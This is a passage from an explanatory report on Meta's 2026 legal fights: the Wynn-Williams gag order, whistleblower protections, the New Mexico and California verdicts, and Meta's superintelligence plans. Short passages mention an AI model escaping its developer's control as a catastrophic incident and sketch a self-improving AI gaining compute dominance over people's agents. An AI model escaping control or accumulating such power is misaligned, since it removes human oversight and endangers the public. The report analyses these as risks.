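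On 31 March Gowen refused to lift the order. He also suggested that Wynn-Williams could not speak informally with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they or their aides might repeat her allegations in public. She testified to the Senate nine days later. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for her testimony.

### What counts as promoting a book

TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* reported that the interim order would stay in place unless the full arbitration reversed it. The American Arbitration Association appointed a second arbitrator in May 2025 to hear the whole case. In March 2026 he confirmed that Wynn-Williams could speak about subjects such as AI and digital warfare. But the order does not define "promoting", and most of the later dispute has been about that word.

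Meta complained that month about several of her public appearances in Britain. One of its lawyers had gone to an event and taken photographs. Wynn-Williams says Meta produced no evidence that she had mentioned the company or the book at any of them, and relied instead on other people having mentioned the book, held up a copy or sold it. Meta asked the arbitrator to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation and to make her pay its legal fees and hand over her income from the events.

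In April the arbitrator told Wynn-Williams that she would probably break the order if she chose to appear somewhere she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale and that her presence would encourage people to buy it. Her lawyers objected that airports and grocery stores sell the book. They asked how the test applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, but the arbitrator declined to be more specific.

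Wynn-Williams went to the Hay Festival on 31 May, after persuading the organisers not to sell her book, and sat silently through her own panel. The other speakers were the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the legal scholar Tim Wu, both critics of Meta. Meta had warned in writing that her attendance might be a breach. On 12 June it asked for immediate sanctions, citing the other panellists' remarks and reports that sales had risen. It also asked for a list of her future engagements.

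Meta's complaint about Hay has some basis. Appearing on stage in silence may sell more books than speaking would, and Wynn-Williams has acknowledged that she was protesting against the order. But she reasonably feared that cancelling would also draw attention to the book, and she could not have known from the arbitrator's test which choice was safer.

Meta's main claim in the arbitration is the larger financial threat to Wynn-Williams. The company is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, so 16 breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 she received. It also wants compensatory and punitive damages, and her proceeds from any book sales that it attributes to the breaches. No final award against her has become public.

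### The federal lawsuit

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in Northern California. She asked the court to cancel the interim order and stop the arbitration, according to her lawyers' announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026).

Her first argument concerns free speech. Wynn-Williams (2026) explains in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the association's rules let an arbitrator grant only remedies that a court could grant. American courts very rarely ban speech before anyone has shown it to be unlawful. She argues that no court could have issued this order and that Gowen therefore exceeded his powers.

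Meta can reply that the First Amendment restrains the government, while Meta is a private company enforcing a promise, and that people can sign away some of their right to speak. Wynn-Williams's argument is stronger against the parts of the order that go beyond her promise. The contract covered her own comments, but the order also restricts her lawyers and any "promotion" of the book, including passages that nobody has found to be disparaging.

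She also relies on the Ending Forced Arbitration Act of 2022, because her book accuses Kaplan of sexual harassment. This federal law lets a person who alleges such harassment reject an arbitration agreement made before the dispute arose, and it leaves a court to decide whether the law applies. She signed the contract after the alleged harassment, so it may not predate the dispute. Her lawyers answer that the present dispute began with her disclosures years later. Meta can respond that the argument over Kaplan was already under way in 2017, and that much of the book has nothing to do with harassment.

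Wynn-Williams says Meta's public promises should stop it from arbitrating. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would no longer force harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 Meta's board, opposing a shareholder proposal she had helped to organise, told shareholders that the company did not require or encourage staff "to remain silent about harassment or discrimination". These statements are embarrassing for Meta, but they may not help her much in court. The 2018 promise concerned employees' harassment claims, and this case is Meta's claim for breach of contract. The 2022 statement referred to "employment agreements", which may not include severance terms.

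Finally, she argues that the contract was invalid from the start, because of duress and because it breaks labour law. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that companies generally may not offer severance agreements that forbid workers to disparage them, according to NZ Herald. Her motion also cites a 2024 decision against a milder clause in another Meta separation agreement. But federal labour law does not protect supervisors, and Wynn-Williams was a director with staff in several countries. This is probably why she repeatedly says in her complaint that she could not hire people or approve budgets on her own judgement.

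At a hearing in August 2026, Meta countered that when Wynn-Williams took the money, she agreed to arbitrate such disputes, according to Law360. This is a strong position in an American court. Federal law favours arbitration agreements, and judges seldom overturn an arbitrator's decision merely because they disagree with it.

By early December 2026, no ruling on her requests had become public, nor had any result from the full arbitration hearing due in October. On 4 December, Wilkins described the order as still in force and quoted a late-November essay in which Wynn-Williams wrote that she was scared and had begun to censor herself.

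### Which disclosures the law protects

When journalists asked whether Meta was silencing a whistleblower, a spokesperson replied that whistleblower status protects "communications to the government, not disgruntled activists trying to sell books", according to EMEA Tribune's *Meta takes aim at ex-employee’s memoir ‘Careless People’*. That fairly summarizes most federal law, but the law in California, where Meta has its headquarters, protects more than communications to the government.

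| Disclosure | Main protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Its rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to impede reports | The report must concern a possible breach of securities law |
| To Congress | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees for reporting certain frauds | Private employees have no general protection on other subjects |
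| To a government agency or a manager, about lawbreaking | California's Labor Code forbids retaliation | The employee must have reasonable cause to believe someone broke the law |
| To anyone, about unlawful acts in the workplace | California's Silenced No More Act makes severance terms that forbid this unenforceable | The act took effect in 2022 and doesn't cover lawful conduct, however harmful |
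| To named recipients, about catastrophic AI risks | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Only employees responsible for safety risks qualify |

Wynn-Williams's 2024 report to the SEC is the best protected of her disclosures, but her severance contract barred her from receiving money from any claim a government agency brought on her behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and it has penalised other companies for making departing staff give up such awards.

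Her Senate testimony had limited statutory protection. A private contract cannot lawfully stop someone from obeying a subpoena, but a former employee who briefs a senator's staff voluntarily has less protection, as Gowen's remark about legislators showed. The Silenced No More Act might protect her account of harassment if a court applies it to a contract that predates the act by more than four years, but it would do little to protect her chapters on China.

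SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

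### An example from an AI laboratory

Suppose a researcher who tests Meta's models for biological risks finds that a new one gives a novice real help towards making a weapon, and the company then publishes a safety report that calls the risk low. The researcher could tell a manager or use the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The researcher could also go to the attorney general without telling Meta first. The misleading report could justify this, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If investors had relied on the report, the researcher could also report to the SEC. A 2016 federal law would also let the researcher give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official in order to report a suspected breach of law.

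Telling a newspaper would be much riskier. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside scientists or the public, even if the attorney general does nothing, so Meta could dismiss the researcher and sue for breach of confidentiality. Frances Haugen gave her documents to both the SEC and the Wall Street Journal. A researcher who did the same today would have clear protection only for the disclosure to the SEC.

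Other people at the company would have even less protection. SB 53 would not cover an engineer on the advertising team who happened to see the test results, or a contractor who had run the tests. The engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only with reasonable cause to believe that Meta had broken a law. A model that manipulated lonely teenagers but did not threaten mass casualties would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. Meta could also defend calling the risk "low", since SB 53 excuses a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

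The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI dangers or breaches of federal law to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and it would stop employers from using contracts or arbitration agreements to remove those protections. It would not protect a researcher who went to the press. Congress is not known to have passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

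### Effects on the public record

Meta's action has reduced what the public hears from Wynn-Williams. She says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book, including interviews with CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Some of those interviewers would have asked hard questions, such as why she gave the Senate conflicting answers on Hong Kong and Taiwan. By keeping her from interviews, Meta has also shielded her account, including its weaker parts, from scrutiny.

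It is harder to show that the order has silenced others. Wynn-Williams's lawyers say Meta means to frighten potential whistleblowers, but they cannot count people who stayed quiet. Jason Sattizahn, Cayce Savage and four colleagues sent their disclosure to Congress two months after the order, and Attaullah Baig sued that September. Most of them went first to regulators or lawmakers. They may have avoided books and interviews because of the case, but a careful lawyer would have advised the same route anyway.

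If such contracts do deter people, they probably don't deter everyone equally. A former employee who has a modest, accurate story but needs the severance money for a mortgage has good reason to say nothing. Someone who is very angry, or wealthy enough to risk a lawsuit, is more likely to speak. The public may therefore hear too much from the most aggrieved witnesses and miss many of the accounts that would be easiest to trust.

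Meta's legal action does not settle whether Wynn-Williams's allegations are true. Meta could enforce the same contract whether or not the author was honest, and it chose a procedure in which nobody had to establish what happened at Facebook, so it cannot fairly cite the result as proof that the book is wrong. Its failure to sue for defamation is not an admission either, though her lawyers imply that it is. Such a suit would have forced Meta to hand over internal documents and, very probably, to prove that she knew her statements were false or didn't care whether they were.

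## What courts and settlements established in 2026

In 2026, Meta had to defend itself before a jury in four civil cases, where the plaintiffs generally had to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. The arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, by contrast, never required Meta to contest the truth of what she wrote.

### New Mexico's child safety case

New Mexico accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the dangers to children on its platforms. The First Judicial District Court split the case in two (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Between 2 February and 24 March, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting those dangers or failing to disclose them. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury.

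Some of the evidence came from an undercover operation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the state's investigators opened Facebook and Instagram accounts in the names of invented children. Three men contacted the accounts and asked for sex, and officers arrested two of them after they went to a motel expecting to meet a 12-year-old girl.

Arturo Béjar testified to jurors on 10 February that Instagram is very good at matching people with their interests, and that if a user's interest is little girls, "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls". Internal documents support his testimony. In a June 2019 test, Meta found that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's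 rules. The 80 per cent figure comes from only one employee, but both documents date from years before the state sued.

Jason Sattizahn also testified, and on 4 March jurors watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition, according to a photo caption in the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026).

The jury sided with the state on both of its claims, misleading statements and unconscionable practices. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico would have stayed off the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 37,500 and applied that number to each claim, which doubled the fine, MLex reported. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) noted that 37,500 is a quarter of the state's teenagers. The number is not a measurement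 of how many teenagers Meta misled, since the jurors said it was a compromise and the $375 million total was about a fifth of what the state wanted.

In his August judgment, Biedscheid set out the evidence that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. Several witnesses had described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation that drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies, said that emotion, novelty and reward drive teenagers' decisions and make them "very vulnerable". One of its diagrams linked fewer notifications to less time spent on the app. By August 2022 Meta's researchers had found that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

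Judge Biedscheid also accepted much of Béjar's objection to Meta's published "prevalence" reports. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems by its own methods, not what users experience. Biedscheid found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people or correct Meta's misrepresentations. He added that they were hard to find because Meta does not link to them when someone signs up.

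Biedscheid's findings on cause are easier to dispute. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and weighed the evidence as a whole, including testimony from a psychiatrist who treats children in the state.

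Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. His estimate also covers every platform. The judge acknowledged that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than use Instagram, and that sextortion, the threat to publish a victim's intimate pictures, happens mainly on Snapchat. He concluded that Meta is one substantial cause of the problem among several.

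Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the harm to children as the pollution. This let him order changes to the platforms without restricting particular posts, which the First Amendment and Section 230 protect. Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users publish. The New Mexico Department of Justice called his judgment the first to reject Meta's defence under that law.

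The $567 million goes into a five-year fund. Biedscheid refused the state's request that Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), but he ordered Meta to keep Instagram accounts private by default for users under 18 and to stop recommending those accounts to other people. Young users will need a parent's consent to change the default settings. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* reports that he left WhatsApp out of the order because he found it did not contribute to the nuisance.

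These changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta has said it will appeal. The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* put at about $60 billion.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in a California state court decided a case brought by one person, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M. She said that Meta and YouTube had deliberately hooked her as a child, knowing that this could harm her mental health. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent, whether they had failed to warn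 her of the dangers, and whether such conduct was a substantial cause of her harm.

Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri both testified in person. The plaintiff's lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with old internal documents that set targets for time spent on the apps, which seemed to conflict with what he had told Congress. Zuckerberg said the company had deliberately dropped such targets. The exchange bears on Sattizahn's accusation that Zuckerberg lied to Congress about engagement, but the jury did not have to decide whether his earlier testimony was true.

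On 25 March the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70 per cent of each, or $4.2 million in all. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and no appeal court is known to have ruled on it.

The money is trivial for Meta, but the punitive award matters because California allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter test than the usual civil standard. The verdict concerns one young woman, and Meta had argued that other things in her life explained her troubles. Many similar claims are pending, and other juries may reach different verdicts.

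### The states' trial in Oakland

The federal trial that opened on 18 August would have tested the whistleblowers' claims about children more thoroughly than either earlier case. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta together in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first. They accused the company of designing features that addict children, hiding the harm from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent.

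Megan O'Neill, a lawyer for California, told the eight jurors they would see a Meta study titled "The young ones are the best ones", according to Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). She also said that when Meta discovered a child under 13 on Facebook, it disabled that account but left the child's connected Instagram account running. If this is true, it would be hard for Meta to claim it didn't know the child's age. But opening statements are not evidence, and the case ended before the jury could decide whether she had proved her claim.

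Béjar was the states' first witness. He testified that, contrary to Meta's public statements, the company did not use its safety research to improve its products. For example, he said engineers had "very good ideas" for keeping material about eating disorders away from young users, but the review process left only "a little pebble that didn't make a difference". As a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, he was well placed to see what happened to safety proposals, though not necessarily to know why reviewers had cut them back.

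Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, began by conceding that some children lie about their age to get onto the apps, that some teenagers struggle to manage their time there, and that people post harmful material. He described much of the lawsuit as a disagreement about how Meta should improve, and said the evidence would show that its efforts were real. That defense is a better answer to the charge that Meta did nothing than to the charge that it misled people about the results.

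The court had expected Zuckerberg to testify during the six-week trial, but Meta settled on 26 August. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gave the total that day as $17 billion for 47 states, while later reports put it at up to $18 billion for 48. To end the states' claims, Meta agreed to pay and to strengthen protections for young people on Facebook and Instagram. It is not reported to have admitted wrongdoing, and the jury gave no verdict.

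The 130-page agreement also covered the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026), a Reuters report, said that six states settled their lawsuits over the scandal for $459.2 million as part of the deal. Most of the other states gave up any future claims about it. Florida refused to sign because it thought the agreement too lenient. New Mexico also stayed out, and less than two weeks later it took Meta to trial over Cambridge Analytica.

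### Cambridge Analytica and the privacy case

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook had allowed a researcher to offer a personality quiz on its platform. At the time, such apps could collect data about their users and those users' Facebook friends, so the researcher obtained data from as many as 87 million profiles even though only a few hundred thousand people took the quiz. Cambridge Analytica got the data from him without the users' consent and used it to target political advertisements. When the scandal broke in 2018, Facebook promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected.

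New Mexico sued Meta in 2021, and the trial began in Santa Fe on 8 September 2026 before Judge Francis Mathew. The jury had to decide whether 29 public statements by the company and its executives were misleading and, if so, whether the company had made them wilfully. The statements fell into five categories: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the investigation that Facebook promised after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

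Much of the insider evidence came from Meta's own leaders. The state played video depositions of Zuckerberg, recorded on 14 July 2026, and of Sheryl Sandberg (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). The state's lawyer, Randi McGinn, questioned Zuckerberg largely about moderation, including cross-check, which Frances Haugen's documents had exposed. She asked Sandberg about the company's messages on privacy, its handling of hate speech and misinformation, and the promised investigation of app developers.

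On 25 September the jury found 26 of the 29 statements wilfully deceptive. Nine of the 26 concerned the company's response to Cambridge Analytica. The best-known statement in the case was Zuckerberg's 2010 promise to users: "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) presented it as a statement the jury did not believe.

This is also one of the harder findings to defend. Meta maintains that it does not sell user data, which may be literally true, because it charges advertisers to reach people without giving them the information it uses to find those people. But the promise could still mislead, since someone who read it would hardly have guessed that a quiz taken by a friend could pass their details to a stranger. The nine findings on the response to Cambridge Analytica depend less on the meaning of a word like "sell",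 because whether Meta audited apps and notified people as it had promised is a question of fact.

Early reports differed on what the verdict covered. ABC News' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) dealt only with privacy and the data scandal, but Hendricks wrote that jurors had found wilful violations in all five categories, three of which concern moderation. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), which summarises the signed judgment, supports Hendricks's account. It lists misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement among the subjects of the 26 statements.

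The state won on 31 of the 34 questions on the verdict form. Twenty-nine questions were about individual statements, and the other five each asked whether Meta had engaged in unconscionable practices in one category. Jurors answered yes to all five, so the state's three losses were all on individual statements.

After hearing Meta's defence, a jury found that the company wilfully misled people about whether it applied its rules equally. This is the closest a court has come to confirming what Haugen revealed about cross-check, which Meta's own Oversight Board had earlier criticised.

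### How the jury counted 43.9 million violations

In the child safety case, jurors had counted the young people who would have stayed away if they had been better informed. In the privacy case, jurors counted the people each statement was likely to reach, using two figures that Hendrix found on the verdict form.

| Where the statement appeared | Statements | Violations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
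| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Company channels, such as its newsroom, executives' Facebook posts and earnings calls | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| All | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

The larger figure is roughly the population of New Mexico, and the smaller one is an estimate of how many people there used Facebook in 2020. The jury therefore assumed that a statement in a major newspaper reached every resident of the state, including those who had never used Facebook.

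Hendricks reported more than 18.1 million violations in the Cambridge Analytica category. The category contained nine statements, so that total is possible only if eight appeared in major news outlets and one on a company channel. The company's public response to the scandal was therefore expensive partly because so many newspapers and broadcasters carried it.

The Unfair Practices Act allows a maximum of $5,000 per violation, so the 43,899,720 violations come to $219,498,600,000. The jury also found five wilful unconscionable practices, one for each category, which would have added $25,000 at the same rate. In March, the equivalent finding doubled the fine because that jury counted people under both claims.

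### Why the judge set $25 billion

The jury in the privacy case decided only liability and the number of violations, and left the size of the award to Mathew. New Mexico's law sets a maximum per violation but no minimum, so he had wide discretion. At a hearing on 1 October, McGinn asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, which she said the verdict and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process would support. She argued the court should address Meta in "the only language it understands, which is money". Meta asked for no more than $3.45 billion and said a much larger award would be unconstitutional.

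On 21 October Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He found that state law warranted the full $219 billion but reduced it by almost nine-tenths, which works out to about $569 per violation. The amount is roughly seven times what Meta proposed and well below the least the state wanted. He wrote that the company's wrongdoing "goes to the heart of Facebook's core business practices". He has not yet decided what changes, if any, to order in the company's conduct.

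The award is five times the $5 billion that the FTC obtained over the same scandal in 2019, and a little over 40 per cent of Meta's profit for 2025. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that it grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays. That comes to $3.75 billion a year. Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects an appeal to take two or three years, which would add $7.5 billion to $11.25 billion if the award stood. The money would go to the state's schools.

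The New Mexico verdict makes the August settlement embarrassing for the states that signed it. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation at Stanford, told Hendrix that it suggests Florida's attorney general may have been right to accuse those states of settling for too little. That judgement may be premature, because Meta is contesting New Mexico's award, while the other states already have a deal.

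### What the judge found about Zuckerberg

Mathew went further than a jury verdict against a company, which doesn't show what individual leaders knew. He found that Zuckerberg knew users did not understand their privacy settings and exploited their confusion, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026), which attributes this to the newsletter The Rundown. The headline of Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump ally's 'clearly intentional' deception with historic penalty* (2026) quotes his view that the company's conduct was "clearly intentional."

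If The Rundown's summary is accurate, this is the most direct judicial finding about Zuckerberg's state of mind in any of the 2026 cases. The whistleblowers had mostly indirect evidence on this point. A judge who has seen the evidence and Zuckerberg's deposition is better placed than they are to say what the evidence proves.

The finding also concerns only privacy settings, so it doesn't establish that Zuckerberg knew of harm to children or lied about China. He could have known that users misunderstood their settings without knowing that a particular public statement was false. Mathew was deciding how much Meta should pay. Zuckerberg was not a defendant, and the finding carries no penalty for him.

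### Meta's grounds for appeal

Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal. In closing arguments, its lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said that New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years of preparation. The number of breaches matters less than it would in a case about lost data alone, because the state accused Facebook of misleading people about who could see their data and what it would do after the scandal. A single breach would be enough to support that accusation. The statements date from 2010 to 2021, and their age doesn't affect whether they were false, though the oldest are a poor guide to how Meta communicates now.

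Meta also argues that nobody proved any consumer was misled. Its attorney Matt Nicholson told the court that the jury had made no finding "that any New Mexican heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). This argument is unlikely to overturn the verdict, because the Unfair Practices Act covers statements that tend to deceive, whether or not they succeed. It is much stronger against the size of the penalty, because charging Meta for 2.1 million violations over one sentence printed in a newspaper seems excessive when most residents probably never read it.

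Meta's lawyers have added that the act does not protect people who were not using Facebook at the time. Even if they are right, excluding those people would still leave 36,052,848 violations across all 26 statements and a maximum penalty of about $180 billion, far above what Mathew awarded. Meta therefore needs the appeal court to reject counting by audience altogether. If each misleading statement were a single violation, the maximum for all 26 would be $130,000, absurdly small for a company of Meta's size. Neither way of counting produces a sensible penalty by itself, which is a good reason for a judge to have discretion over the amount.

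C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech". Meta says the First Amendment protects its decisions about what to allow on its platforms. It has a reasonable case where the state is challenging those decisions, and some general remarks about fighting hate speech may be closer to expressions of intent than to statements of fact. But the First Amendment gives much less protection to a company that misleads customers about its own product, so Meta's argument is stronger on moderation than on the handling of users' data.

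Legal experts expect Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico to shrink. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that the company has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. Daryl Lim, a legal scholar at Penn State, was more cautious, telling Reuters that the Constitution generally protects against excessive fines but that, because of how New Mexico's law is written, the size of this one doesn't automatically make it invalid.

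Appeal courts usually defer to juries and trial judges on the facts but decide questions of law afresh. Meta's best arguments concern how to count violations and how large a fine may be, which are mostly legal questions. It could therefore win a very large reduction in the fine even if the finding that it wilfully misled the public stands. That finding is better evidence about the company's honesty than the $25 billion.

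In a smaller case on a related problem, a California court signed a $50 million judgment and an injunction over app developers' access to information that users had restricted through their privacy settings, according to PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls*.

### Which accusations the courts have tested

No court has tested Wynn-Williams's claims about China. Neither the arbitration nor her own lawsuit requires anyone to decide them, and New Mexico's two cases did not deal with China.

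The courts also haven't ruled on whether Meta retaliated against Attaullah Baig, whose lawsuit was dismissed, or Wynn-Williams, whose lawsuit is pending. They haven't ruled on Sattizahn's and Cayce Savage's main accusation either, that lawyers controlled and censored research into harm. Meta cross-examined Sattizahn when he testified in the child safety trial, but the jury didn't have to decide whether that accusation was true.

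In the table, "finding" means a jury or judge ruled against Meta as a company, except in the last row. Meta is contesting both New Mexico judgments.

| Accusation | Main whistleblowers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta knew its apps harmed teenagers and carried on | Haugen, Béjar | Finding: New Mexico child safety judgment, August |
| Meta misled the public about children's safety | Haugen, Béjar | Finding: New Mexico jury, March |
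| Meta misled the public about enforcing its rules equally | Haugen | Finding: New Mexico jury, September |
| Meta cut back its engineers' safety proposals | Béjar | Settlement without a finding: Oakland |
| Meta avoided learning which users were under 13 | Sattizahn, Savage | Settlement without a finding on the states' related claim about children's data: Oakland |
| Lawyers suppressed research into harm in virtual reality | Sattizahn, Savage | No test |
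| Facebook neglected governments' fake accounts | Zhang | No test |
| Facebook built censorship tools for China, offered user data and misled Congress | Wynn-Williams | No test |
| WhatsApp left users' data exposed | Baig | No test: lawsuit dismissed on other grounds |
| Meta retaliated against people who spoke out | Wynn-Williams, Baig | No test: one lawsuit dismissed, one pending |
| Zuckerberg personally knew of harm or deception | Haugen, Béjar, Wynn-Williams | Finding on privacy settings only: New Mexico judge, October |

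## Meta's pursuit of superintelligence and its handling of AI risks, 2025 to 2026

The 2026 judgments concern Meta's social networks, and much of the conduct behind them predates Meta's first chatbot. The company's current AI effort dates from June 2025, when Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Wang's former company, Scale AI. The seven main whistleblowers had left by then, so evidence about the new group comes from Meta's own publications, leaked and unsealed documents, outside testers and other former employees.

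*'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely because of AI. That is about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Spending on this scale gives the company a strong reason to release products quickly, whatever its leaders believe about the risks.

Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without open weights, and an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. Meta also offers Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. CNA reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Meta has reached the public quickly but still trails technically, as the strongest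 public models at the end of 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Meta's policy on open weights has shifted twice. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as Fortune (2025) recalled, though he also said on a podcast that a big change in capabilities might make release unsafe. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In August 2026 he promised to resume releasing "some" open models soon. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reported that Meta intended to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Zuckerberg had stated the safety exception from early on, though critics call the shifts opportunism. The decision to release weights matters because Meta cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they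 can train away its safeguards.

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

In a short July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that people should direct superintelligence towards their own goals instead of leaving a few institutions to automate all valuable work. He gave the full argument on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words.

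Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it. He concludes that safety depends on the balance of power. If everyone has a capable agent, the agents will check one another, much as competing interests do in a democracy. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that others raise.

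The lawyer example works because one lawyer can answer another, but a single attacker with a biological weapon could kill a great many people even if millions of others had equally good AI. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the development of cures. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is a poor plan for an event that might kill thousands the first time, though it is reasonable for spam or fraud. It is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own safety rules, which call for safeguards before release.

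Zuckerberg takes the danger of self-improving AI more seriously. He writes that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that companies devote "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's goals, but a majority may not be enough. A self-improving system might get 10 per cent of all computing power, for example, and people's agents the other 90. If only the system became 100 times as efficient, it would have about eleven times as much effective computing power as all the agents together. The proposal works only if people's agents also get most of the efficiency gains, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain how companies would ensure that.

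The weakest step in Zuckerberg's argument concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He argues that nobody will trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise AI agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Meta's history is evidence against this. Billions of people use its apps every day, yet about half of Instagram's users reported a bad experience in a single week, according to a survey Arturo Béjar cited to Zuckerberg. People keep using products that partly harm them, especially when their friends are there or the harm builds up slowly.

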